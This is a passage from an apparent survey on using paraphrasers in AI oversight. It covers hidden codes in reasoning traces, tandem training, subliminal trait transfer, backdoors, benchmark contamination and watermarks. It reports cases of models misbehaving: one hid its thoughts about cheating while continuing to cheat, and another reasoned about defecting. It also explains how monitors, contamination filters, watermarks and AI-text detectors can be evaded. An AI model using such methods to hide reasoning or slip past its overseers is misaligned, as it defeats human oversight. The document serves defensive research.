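In one condition, which resembled paraphrasing inside the reasoning process, the researchers paraphrased the first half of a trace, had the model continue from there, and told it to note any suspected change as it reasoned. Detection was again close to chance. In another test, they told the models that one step had been paraphrased and asked them to identify it. All four models were right less than 10% of the time. When the researchers instead inserted a step unrelated to the problem, the models found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time.

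The models detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own. They seem to detect odd reasoning in general rather than departures from their own style, so a fluent paraphrase gives them little to detect.

These results are reassuring about evaluations that edit a trace once. They are weaker evidence about a paraphraser that edits every paragraph, which gives the model many more chances to notice. An edit can also affect a model that can't report it, as Roger's accuracy loss suggests. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models, because outsiders can't insert text into those models' traces. They also didn't train any model to detect edits, and a model trained through a paraphraser would encounter many edits it could learn from.

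### Tandem training

Instead of rewriting a strong model's trace, a developer can have a weaker model write part of it. In *tandem training*, which West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, adapted from earlier work on chess, the stronger "senior" model learns while the weaker "junior" model stays frozen:

1. Give both models the same problem.
2. Before each new word, toss a coin to decide which model writes it.
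3. Check the final answer.
4. Train the senior on the joint solutions that were correct, and discard the others.

During training, a solution usually succeeds only if the junior model can continue from what the senior model wrote, so the senior learns to write in a way the junior can follow. The developer doesn't have to define what makes a trace readable. After training, the senior works alone.

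West and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The senior was a version of Llama-2-7b that had learned to add a copy of each calculation in double angle brackets. The junior, a chat version of the same model, didn't use this notation. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%. The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still well above the junior's 24%. When the researchers trained the senior on its own solutions instead, the notation stayed at 99% and accuracy fell from 40% to 34%. The junior's participation therefore removed the notation, but the simple training method probably caused most of the loss in accuracy.

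The senior also adopted the junior's language. When the junior worked in German, French or Serbian, the senior stopped using English within 50 updates, and with a Bulgarian junior, within 80. This shows that the pressure is strong, but also that tandem training makes traces readable to the junior in particular, which would not help an English-speaking auditor if the senior had switched to Bulgarian.

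The experiment used small, old models and measured visible jargon, not hidden codes. Tandem training should make some hidden codes less reliable, because if the senior encodes bits in its choice of synonyms, the junior makes about half of those choices instead. The senior can still send a message by repeating it, as it could with a paraphraser that changes only some expressions. West and colleagues also warn that training both models could let private codes emerge, and that the method might make traces more persuasive where that is undesirable.

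Schulz describes a similar proposal by Caleb Biddulph, which nobody had implemented as of October 2025. A model in training starts a trace, and a frozen model takes over at a random point and finishes it. The developer rewards the first model only for the last step it wrote before the switch. The first model therefore learns to write steps the frozen model can use, and gets no reward for notes the frozen model can't understand.

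Schulz's own proposal, trusted KV caching, keeps the words the same but changes how the model reads them. A language model stores intermediate results about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Under Schulz's proposal, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning would produce these results. If the trained model has come to use "Sun" to mean heads, the frozen copy will store only what "Sun" ordinarily suggests. But the trained model still chooses the words, so it could use a code simple enough to decode while writing a single token.

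### What a monitor gains and loses

Raw traces can be hard to read even when nobody is hiding anything. Bronson Schoen reads them at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that works with OpenAI. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about a podcast interview with Schoen, lists words that became much more common during training, including "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade". Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. In one trace, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a math problem, unrelated to the text around it.

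A monitor could read a plain-English version of a reasoning trace more easily, but the paraphraser would often have to guess at the meaning. For example, "illusions" in a trace sometimes seems to refer to creating a false impression. Changing it to "mistakes" may remove a warning sign, while changing it to "deception" may cause a false alarm. Either way, the fluent rewrite hides the guess from the monitor, so the paraphraser should mark uncertain passages and quote the original words.

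Odd wording can also be informative. Schoen found that models use "Myself", with a capital M, for the copy of the model that is running. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, one model reasoned that "Myself" could defect because the copies would disappear after getting the reward. Changing "Myself" to "I" would make the sentence more natural but remove a clue about how the model thinks of itself. A summary would probably leave out such details, along with exact figures. Even full rewrites in the loan test sometimes made exact figures vague.

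Paraphrasing might also protect a monitor from persuasive language. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. Suppose an agent writes, "The user obviously wants me to skip this tedious check." A neutral paraphrase, "The agent skipped the check because it believed the user wanted this," changes the tone but keeps the excuse. The developer could remove the excuse by having a program list the agent's actions separately from its reasons. But sometimes the reasons reveal the misbehavior, so the monitor needs to see both.

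Familiar style does help some readers. Anwar and colleagues' sentinel made better loan decisions after restating the summaries in its own style, but it wasn't tasked with catching misbehavior. A direct test for monitors would compare the same monitor's performance on the original traces, the rewritten ones, and both, at the same false-positive rate. The value of using both depends on whether the monitor misses the same cases in both versions. A monitor that catches 70% of cases with either version would catch 91% with both if the misses were independent, but still only 70% if they were identical. Acting on an alarm from either version can also nearly double the false alarms.

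Schulz proposes training a translator for traces too strange to paraphrase. The translator starts as a copy of the reasoning model, takes the question, the original trace and the answer as input, and writes a new trace. Its score is based on the probability that an earlier version of the reasoning model, from before it could have learned a code, assigns to the new trace and the answer together. The translator gets a low score if its trace points to a different answer or uses language that the earlier model can't interpret.

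The score measures how plausible the translation is, not how accurate it is. If a model cheated to get its answer, an invented account of honest work could score higher than a true account of the cheating. The translator also starts as a copy of the reasoning model, so it might share that model's preference for hiding something. Schulz suggests starting from the earlier model instead, though that model would understand less of the code. As a first test, a developer could teach a model to substitute certain words and check whether the translator restores the originals.

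An overseer should always keep the original trace. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their traces and logs, which made the misbehavior much easier to notice. Rein recommends treating traces as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. A summarizer that prepares traces for a monitor is one of those systems. An agent could use its trace to tell the summarizer to leave something out, much as attackers plant instructions in emails.

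### Summaries written for users

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the raw traces from users and showed them model-written summaries instead. Google and Anthropic later introduced summaries too. A monitor needs the full trace, because a summary for users should be short and easy to follow, and the company may want to leave out offensive remarks or details that would help competitors copy the model.

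Keeping the raw reasoning trace separate from the summary shown to users can make monitoring more reliable. If users saw the raw trace, the company would have a reason to train the model to keep it presentable. Schulz cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalized for thoughts about cheating stopped writing them down but kept cheating. With a separate summary, the company can remove unsuitable material from what users see without changing the trace. This works only if the company doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning model based on its summaries, because doing so would indirectly put the same pressure on the trace.

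Users and outside auditors who have only a summary of a model's reasoning can't check it against the original. If a plan is missing, they can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summarizer omitted it. They also can't test whether the model depends on the exact wording of its reasoning. Asking the model doesn't help much. According to Schoen, a model asked why it kept writing "illusions" will sincerely deny having used the word.

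### Reasoning that is never written down

Paraphrasers, translators and summarizers work only on text, so they can't recover reasoning that a model does internally. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its December report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

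The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes AISI's measurements of how hard a math problem models could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at math doesn't translate directly into an ability to cause harm. But Schulz's safety case depends on the model being unable to do dangerous things without written reasoning, which becomes harder to show as unwritten reasoning improves.

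Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over their chains of thought. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only under explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they leave out content in ordinary use.

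Both trends may continue as developers build stronger models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without a trace when their base model is better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its traces.

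A developer therefore has to measure separately what a model can do without a reasoning trace. Schulz recommends running the usual tests of dangerous abilities with the trace replaced by filler, much as in one of Roger's controls. Some training in this format would make the tests less likely to underestimate the model's abilities.

Paraphrasing traces during training could encourage unwritten reasoning. Each time the paraphraser damages a written step, the model is more likely to get the answer wrong. A model that can do the same step internally avoids that risk, so training may favor leaving the step out of the trace.

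## Rewording training data and test questions

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. They may reword the text first to keep the new model from learning something unwanted along with the useful content. This works only partly, because some of what a model learns from text doesn't depend on the facts or on any particular phrase. Developers also reword the questions they use to test models. Rewording a test question can either hide cheating or expose it.

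### A preference for owls in a list of numbers

In distillation, the *teacher* writes the training text and the *student* learns from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers named owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although the researchers had removed any output that mentioned the trait. This is an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait.

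A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its activations. The vector makes the model favor cats and slightly changes which digits it picks. A student model that learns to imitate those digits acquires a similar vector, which makes it favor cats too.

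In a different model, the vector for cats has different side effects, so the same digits are only weakly linked to it. This would explain why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the effect also appeared only when they trained a small set of added parameters, a common method that takes less compute, and not when they retrained the whole model.

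Students can inherit skills and a tendency to cheat, as well as a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. In another test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess wrote number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model.

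### Paraphrases by a model that loves dolphins

Number sequences are an odd kind of training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, asked whether a trait can pass through ordinary sentences when the teacher controls only the wording. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. Another model wrote 1,000 plain statements that had nothing to do with animals, on subjects such as microscopes and software updates.
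2. A teacher told to love a certain animal paraphrased each statement about 15 times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. A neutral teacher with no favorite did the same.
3. A judge model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything at 0.95 or below. They also discarded paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. For dolphins, these included "sea", "swim" and "fin".
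4. They trained one student on 10,000 of the animal lover's paraphrases and another on 10,000 of the neutral teacher's.
5. They asked each student 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each.

Gisler and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which they gave the dolphin-loving teacher 1,000 sentences that insulted dolphins and the eagle-loving teacher 1,000 that insulted eagles. The table shows how much more often their students named the favored animal than the neutral teacher's student did.

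| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

After training on thousands of insults to dolphins, the student named the dolphin about 52% of the time, up from 32%. The frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause the increase, because the student named the dolphin only 34% of the time after training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults.

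Only dolphins and eagles showed a strong effect. The result for owls could be due to chance. The result for wolves is statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.026), but with five animals in the test, at least one would show a result that strong by chance about 12% of the time.

The conclusion depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. A second judge model checked the dolphin and eagle data and rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted. Among the rejected insults, the researchers found seven (0.3% of the accepted insults) that the dolphin lover had softened or reversed. One changed a proposal to take money away from dolphins into a proposal to give them more. So few cases are unlikely to explain an 18-point shift.

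A slight difference in tone spread over thousands of sentences would be harder to catch. In the paraphrases of unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. These counts are tiny, and some will differ by chance when so many words are compared. But no people checked the paraphrases, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out small differences in meaning.

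The experiment used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and one harmless kind of trait. Blank and colleagues have since passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't limited to one model. Nobody has yet shown that a dangerous trait passes through paraphrases this faithful.

A paraphraser leaves traces of its own habits in the text it rewords, so a developer who rewords a dataset to remove one model's habits may add another's. Checking the text's meaning will not reveal them. The riskiest paraphraser is one that shares a base model with the student and has traits nobody has tested for. Using the student itself, before the new training, is safer because it can only leave traces of habits it already has.

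### What rewriting by an unrelated model removes

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested that safer choice. Their teacher was a Qwen model told to love owls, wolves or elephants, and their student was Llama-3.3-70B, from a different company. The teacher answered everyday requests and competition math problems, and the researchers removed answers that hinted at the animal, aiming for the student to learn the math without the preference. In some versions, the student reworded the data before training on it.

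| What the student reworded | Preference for the teacher's animal | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Only the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| The answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| The answers, each in one pass | 5% | 53% |

The first row shows that a simple preference can pass between unrelated models after all, though Prasanna and colleagues caution that the student may just have found the animal's name easier to think of. Rewording the answers removed most of the preference, but when the student reworded a long solution in one pass, the result was often much shorter and lost reasoning that the student needed to learn. Rewording it in small pieces kept most of the math and cut the preference by about two-thirds.

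*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting removes less of the trait. When a different model rewrote every answer, the trait usually weakened but survived.

Some training data, such as a list of numbers, can't be reworded, so a developer can reword only the request that produced it. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions around math problems but left the teacher's solutions unchanged. In many cases, the student models still acquired the teacher's trait.

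Their own remedy changes the training process by penalizing the student for moving away from its original predictions. The penalty stays at full strength for the first third of training and then gradually weakens. Across five small models trained on math solutions, it reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.85, and the average gain in math accuracy from 23 points to 22. One model, however, lost seven points of its accuracy gain. The researchers could not reliably pass on misalignment, so they couldn't test whether the penalty prevents it from spreading.

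Repeating a small dataset worked even better in Prasanna and colleagues' test. When the student saw 1,000 examples 16 times each instead of 16,000 examples once, its preference for the animal fell from 34% to 2%, with no loss in math. They suspect that repetition makes the student memorize particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them, but they don't know whether it would work for a more complex trait. Telling the student during training that it loves the animal also helped, because the student then had to change less to match the examples. But this worked well only when the instruction named the right animal, and a developer worried about an unknown trait wouldn't know what to name.

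*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the trait without knowing what it is. The developer trains copies of one base model on different datasets from the same teacher and records how each dataset changes the parameters. A trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while a skill such as math should change some copies far more than others. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the copies. Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait and by 2, 4 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, but dividing by the variances (0.0067 and 2.67) gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill.

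The developer can then exaggerate that direction to see what the model starts to talk about, and subtract it if it is unwanted. Rewording doesn't require knowing the trait either, but it doesn't show the developer what the teacher was passing on. However, the direction-finding method always returns some direction, even if there was no trait to find. Egan and colleagues have tested it only on animal preferences.

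These results may understate how much passes through, because most of them count only the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a student whose teacher favored the color emerald can shift more toward green than toward emerald. In 75% of 900 combinations of trait and training setup, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who checks whether rewording has worked should therefore test for related traits too.

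*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting a watermarked model's outputs before training a student model on them can also stop the student from inheriting the watermark.

### Finding and disabling backdoors

A *backdoor* is a behavior that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an attacker might add the meaningless word "cf" to some negative film reviews in a training set and label them positive. The trained classifier then labels any review containing "cf" as positive but works normally on other reviews.

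*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses rewording to detect inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. ChatGPT paraphrases each input, and the method compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions. An ordinary negative review stays negative when paraphrased, so its classification should not change. If a negative review contains the trigger "cf", the paraphraser will probably drop it, and the classification will change from positive to negative. In tests on four kinds of backdoor, the method outperformed three earlier detectors.

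Such a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. If rewording changes the verdict on 3% of clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, the overseer will get about 30 false alarms for every real one. The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because rewording a question can change its answer in many harmless ways.

Rewording can disable a trigger that nobody has detected, if the model receives only the paraphrase. A developer can also reword the training data, so that the poisoned reviews lose the trigger "cf" but keep their false labels. They then become ordinary labeling mistakes, which do little harm if they are rare.

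A backdoor's trigger can be a style, such as the English of the King James Bible, rather than a word. A paraphraser told to preserve the tone will then preserve the trigger too. Yan and colleagues therefore searched automatically for paraphrasing instructions that removed triggers while keeping the meaning, and their tests included style triggers. Changing a few words isn't enough to remove a style, because it can run through every sentence, but a paraphraser that puts everything into the same plain prose can remove it.

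A trigger that is a topic is harder to remove by rewording because it is part of the meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A faithful paraphraser has to keep the name, so the backdoor would still work. An overseer could look for such a trigger by changing the content, for example by replacing women's names with men's and comparing the answers, but would have to guess what the trigger might be. Rewording the training data may not help either. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a backdoor that responded to a topic survived when another model rewrote every answer in the training data. The prompts stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether rewording them too would have removed the backdoor.

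Dubiński and colleagues' backdoor also passed subliminally to a student model. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. The sequences contained no names and no French, so inspecting them would not have revealed the trigger or the behavior.

### Reworded test questions in training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. If the questions and answers are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Developers search the data for copies, often by looking for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark.

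If such a filter looks for 13 consecutive matching words, changing every thirteenth word defeats it. A 40-word question needs only three changes. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues paraphrased or translated questions from widely used benchmarks and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the results. The reworded questions passed the usual filters, and the model scored about as well on the original benchmarks as GPT-4, a far more capable model.

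They proposed a filter that compares meaning. It searches the training data for the passages most similar to each test question, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is the same question in other words. In two public training sets, they found versions of 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They also found some in data generated by GPT models, so a developer can contaminate a training set unintentionally.

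### Rewording a benchmark to expose memorization

Evaluators can also use rewording to detect memorization, because a model that has learned a benchmark's exact wording should do worse when the questions are reworded. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, tested 26 models on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Performance fell by 2.15% on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 20 of the models. Models with higher original scores tended to lose more.

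Even a small drop can be statistically significant, because each model answers both versions of thousands of questions. Suppose that on a test of 14,000 questions, rewording turns 980 right answers into wrong ones and 700 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is 280 questions, or 2 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net difference would have a standard deviation of √1,680, or about 41, so a loss of 280 is almost certainly not due to chance.

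But accuracy may also fall because the paraphraser damaged some questions, not because the model had memorized the originals. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy, and the paraphraser damages 3% of the questions so badly that the model can only guess among four answers. Its score then falls by 0.03 × (80 − 25) = 1.65 points, which would account for most of a two-point drop. To separate the two causes, an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind, which no model has seen, and have the same paraphraser reword them. If accuracy falls by 2 points on the old questions and 1.5 on the new ones, memorization explains at most about half a point.

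A model that does equally well on the original and reworded questions may still have memorized the answers. Yang and colleagues' model learned from paraphrases and did well on the originals, so what it had memorized did not depend on the wording. Rewording detects only memorized wording. An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorized more has to change the numbers or facts in a question so that the memorized answer is wrong.

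Rewording can also reduce the unfair advantage a model may have on a test that a related model helped to write. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that detect harmful prompts, includes prompts written by a Mistral model. Other Mistral models might recognize these by their style, so the researchers trained a paraphraser to bring the phrasing closer to the original. In an early trial, rewording these prompts lowered one Mistral model's detection rate on the whole test from about 97% to 94%.

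They then compared the reworded prompts with others from people and outside sources. The reworded ones were slightly easier for 20 of the 24 systems, typically by about 3 percentage points. The Mistral models scored between 1.2 and 4.9 points higher on them, no larger an advantage than the other systems had. But each of these differences has a margin of error of 3 to 6 points, so the test could still contain a small trace of Mistral's style that this comparison missed.

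## Choosing where to put a paraphraser

An overseer who is thinking of adding a paraphraser can ask four questions in order:

1. Who needs the signal that rewording would remove?
2. Does the signal lie in formatting, wording or meaning?
3. Who can adapt last, the side that sends the signal or the side that tries to remove it?
4. What does the next reader of the text lose?

Asking the questions in this order saves work because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. If the overseer needs the signal, as with a watermark or the odd string that reveals a jailbreak, the paraphraser has to run after the check that detects it. If the signal is in the formatting, a short program can remove it without changing any words. If it is in the meaning, a faithful paraphraser will keep it, so the overseer has to restrict what the text may contain. The last two questions matter mainly when the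 signal is in the wording and somebody else needs it.

Suppose several copies of a coding model hand work to each other through written notes, and the developer worries that they might coordinate in secret. Only the copies would need a hidden signal, so the developer can try to remove it. A program first standardizes the formatting of the notes, and then a paraphraser rewords them. The next copy needs exact file names and error messages, so a program carries these over unchanged. However, any message hidden in a file name that the model invented would also get through. The developer could prevent this by having a program assign the file names.

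### Who adapts last

Roger and Greenblatt describe hiding information and paraphrasing as a game in which the paraphraser moves second. The developer finishes training the main model and freezes its parameters, so the model can't learn new codes through further training. The developer can then collect the model's outputs, look for codes that survive paraphrasing, and train the paraphraser to break them.

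For this reason, Roger and Greenblatt's test left out attacks that jailbreak the paraphraser and answer structures that it happens to preserve. Both would stop working once the developer trained the paraphraser against them. But Roger and Greenblatt didn't do that training, so they assumed the advantage of going second without measuring it. Anwar and colleagues did train a paraphraser against a fixed code, but the code had only four words and they had a model that openly used it. A developer who goes second but has no example of the code in use may not know what to train against.

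The maker of an AI-text detector is in the opposite position, because anyone who wants to get past a deployed detector can reword a text, check the result and try again. Perrone and Romano describe GradEscape, a 2025 method that trains a small paraphraser against the detector. An attacker without access to the detector's parameters can query it, build an imitation from its answers and train against that instead. GradEscape got past commercial detectors.

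Watermarks are even harder to defend afterward, because rewording removes the green words that serve as evidence. The owner can lower the detection threshold later but can't restore them. Rewording also loses little of the text's meaning. te Lintelo and colleagues measured how close in meaning reworded texts were to the watermarked originals, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1. The average was 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two answers by the same model to the same prompt.

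Being able to check each attempt against a detector helps a rewriter a great deal, so providers face a dilemma in offering one. The final European code of practice on marking AI content asks signatories to offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge, according to a law firm's summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A teacher can use such a tool, but so can a student who wants to know whether an essay needs more rewording. Limiting checks per account would slow the student down, but it would also inconvenience a teacher with many essays to check.

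Only a model that has stopped learning is unable to adapt to a paraphraser. Users can adapt to a deployed paraphraser by searching for prompts that still work after paraphrasing, as attackers did in the tests on Gemini.

The advantage over the model is also easy to lose. If the developer trains the next version with the same paraphraser in place, that version can learn codes that survive it. Selection can have the same effect without training. Schulz points out that when developers fix the problems a monitor finds, they favor the kinds of misbehavior it misses. By the same reasoning, a developer who tests several models with the paraphraser running and keeps the best performer might pick one whose code gets through. A frozen model could also adapt within a long task if it can read its own paraphrased notes and work out which choices survived.

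The developer should therefore settle on a model before choosing and training the paraphraser, keep the paraphraser out of the next model's training, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the paraphraser changes.

### When the benefit exceeds the damage

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off when a monitor reads only the paraphrase. Suppose a share *h* of bad outputs hides its signal in wording, and the monitor catches none of these. Paraphrasing stops a share *r* of them. The other bad outputs, a share 1 − *h*, are bad in ways the monitor can see, but the paraphraser makes some of them vaguer and lowers the monitor's catch rate by *d*. Paraphrasing helps overall if

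*h* · *r* > (1 − *h*) · *d*,

or equivalently if *h* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

With *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.05, the break-even value of *h* is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. If 10% of 1,000 bad outputs hide their signal in wording, the paraphraser stops 60 of them and causes the monitor to miss 45 others. If only 5% do, it stops 30 and causes the monitor to miss about 48.

The value of *d* can be higher than this. In the loan experiment, the aggressive rewrite lowered a reader's rejection rate for bad loans by 8 percentage points. A *d* of 0.08 would raise the break-even value to about 12%, though deciding on loans isn't the same as catching misbehavior.

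A lighter paraphraser may be better even if it removes fewer signals. Suppose one has *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.01. It breaks even when *h* is 4.8%, and it beats the heavier one when *h* is below about 9.1%. Above that, the heavier one removes enough extra signals to outweigh the extra damage it does.

The formula counts all bad outputs equally, but hidden ones may be worse, since a model that hides its signal may be trying to avoid oversight. If each hidden one does five times as much harm as an ordinary bad output, the break-even value with the original numbers falls from 7.7% to 1.6%. But stopping a hidden message is worth less than catching it, because catching it would alert the overseer that the model is hiding things.

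*h* is the hardest number to estimate because it counts the outputs the monitor misses, so an overseer could be on the wrong side of the break-even point and have no way to tell. *h* is probably lower for hidden reasoning than for short hidden messages, which models learn more easily.

### Letting the monitor read the original

The overseer can avoid most of this problem by giving the monitor the original and the recipient only the paraphrase. In a post about their paper, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that trusted, less capable models paraphrase outputs before other copies of a highly capable model see them. If the monitor reads the original, the paraphraser can't lower its catch rate, so *d* is zero and any positive *h* and *r* give some benefit. The overseer then only has to weigh that benefit against the loss of quality for the recipient, the cost and the delay.

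The monitor and the paraphraser can work at the same time, which shortens the delay. If the monitor takes four seconds and the paraphraser six, the recipient waits six seconds instead of ten. The system has to hold the paraphrase until both have finished.

This arrangement requires a monitor that won't act on a hidden message. A copy of the main model is a poor choice because it might decode a request to stay silent. A closely related model could also be risky, since related models may partly decode each other's messages. It is safer to give the original to a trusted monitor from another model family. If the overseer also wants the main model's abilities, a copy of that model can check the paraphrase as a second monitor.

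Someone also has to check the paraphrase for errors and additions, because a monitor that reads only the original will miss them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed how much a rewriter can change without making a text look odd. To stop competitors from training models on a company's reasoning traces, they had a language model rewrite the traces into worse training material while keeping the answers correct and the reasoning coherent. Student models trained on the rewrites lost up to 61.3% in accuracy, and stronger students lost more. The teacher model's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

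In a second version, the rewriter planted an association between a trigger and a target phrase. A student trained on the rewritten traces learned the association, so the company could query the student to show where its training data came from. The method produced almost no false alarms. Ma and colleagues planted this mark to help the company, but anyone who controls a rewriter could plant something else.

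### Adding the watermark last

If a provider watermarks its main model's output and then rewords it with an unwatermarked paraphraser, the rewording can make the watermark undetectable. This now matters for compliance as well as for tracing text. The final European code, published on June 10, 2026, asks signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, Freshfields reports. About 190 organizations had signed by August 2, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the legal duty behind the code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

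The simplest solution is to put the watermark in the paraphraser, since it makes the final choice of each word. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, studied this method at Meta, mainly as a way to protect existing documents:

1. Split the text into sentences or paragraphs.
2. Give a language model each piece, along with some of the text before it, and ask for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
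3. Apply an ordinary watermark, such as the red-green one, as the model writes.
4. To check a text later, add up the evidence from all the pieces.

Some keys give misleading scores because certain phrases are common in ordinary language. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys for each setup and kept the one whose scores on unmarked text were closest to those expected by chance.

The method worked well on books and Wikipedia articles. A provider with time to spare can also have the model write several versions of each passage and keep the one with the strongest mark. The method worked poorly on code, because most changes to a working program risk breaking it. An output paraphraser has the same problem, so a developer worried about hidden signals in code may do better to standardize the code's layout with a formatting program and restrict the model's other choices.

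Having the paraphraser add a watermark doesn't necessarily help the main model send hidden messages. The watermark key influences word choices, such as whether to write "big" or "large", but the main model can't use those choices to send a message as long as it doesn't have the key. The provider could instead add the watermark in a separate rewrite after paraphrasing, but each rewrite can introduce errors.

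A paraphraser can also erase another provider's watermark when a user pastes in text and asks for a new version. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* quotes a measure under which signatories should keep existing "metadata markings" on such input where technically feasible. The quoted passage doesn't mention watermarks carried in the wording itself, and a provider usually can't recognize another's watermark. That may change, since under the code signatories should make their watermark detection interoperable by February 2, 2027. A paraphrasing service could then check the input for a watermark and pass on a note about the text's origin, although the watermark itself would not survive.

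### Keeping the originals

Overseers still need the original output for later checks after the system passes on the paraphrase. The paraphraser may have corrected the model's mistakes or removed evidence of an attack, so overseers have to look for these in the original. New methods for finding codes may also appear, and overseers can try them on old outputs only if the original wording was kept.

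Some existing tests need the originals too. To measure the steganographic gap, the overseer has to intercept a text and replay it to both the receiver and the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to observe the receiver's response without letting the receiver take actions that can't be undone. A developer who has kept only the paraphrases also can't run paraphrase-and-distill, the test described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*.

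An outside auditor who has only the released traces could also get a false result. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a rewriter that keeps the information in a trace but makes the trace less useful for training other models. The rewriter worked against student models with up to 32 billion parameters. If an auditor trained a model on such traces and the model did badly, the cause could be the company's protection against copying rather than a code. Companies that rewrite traces for this purpose should give auditors the originals.

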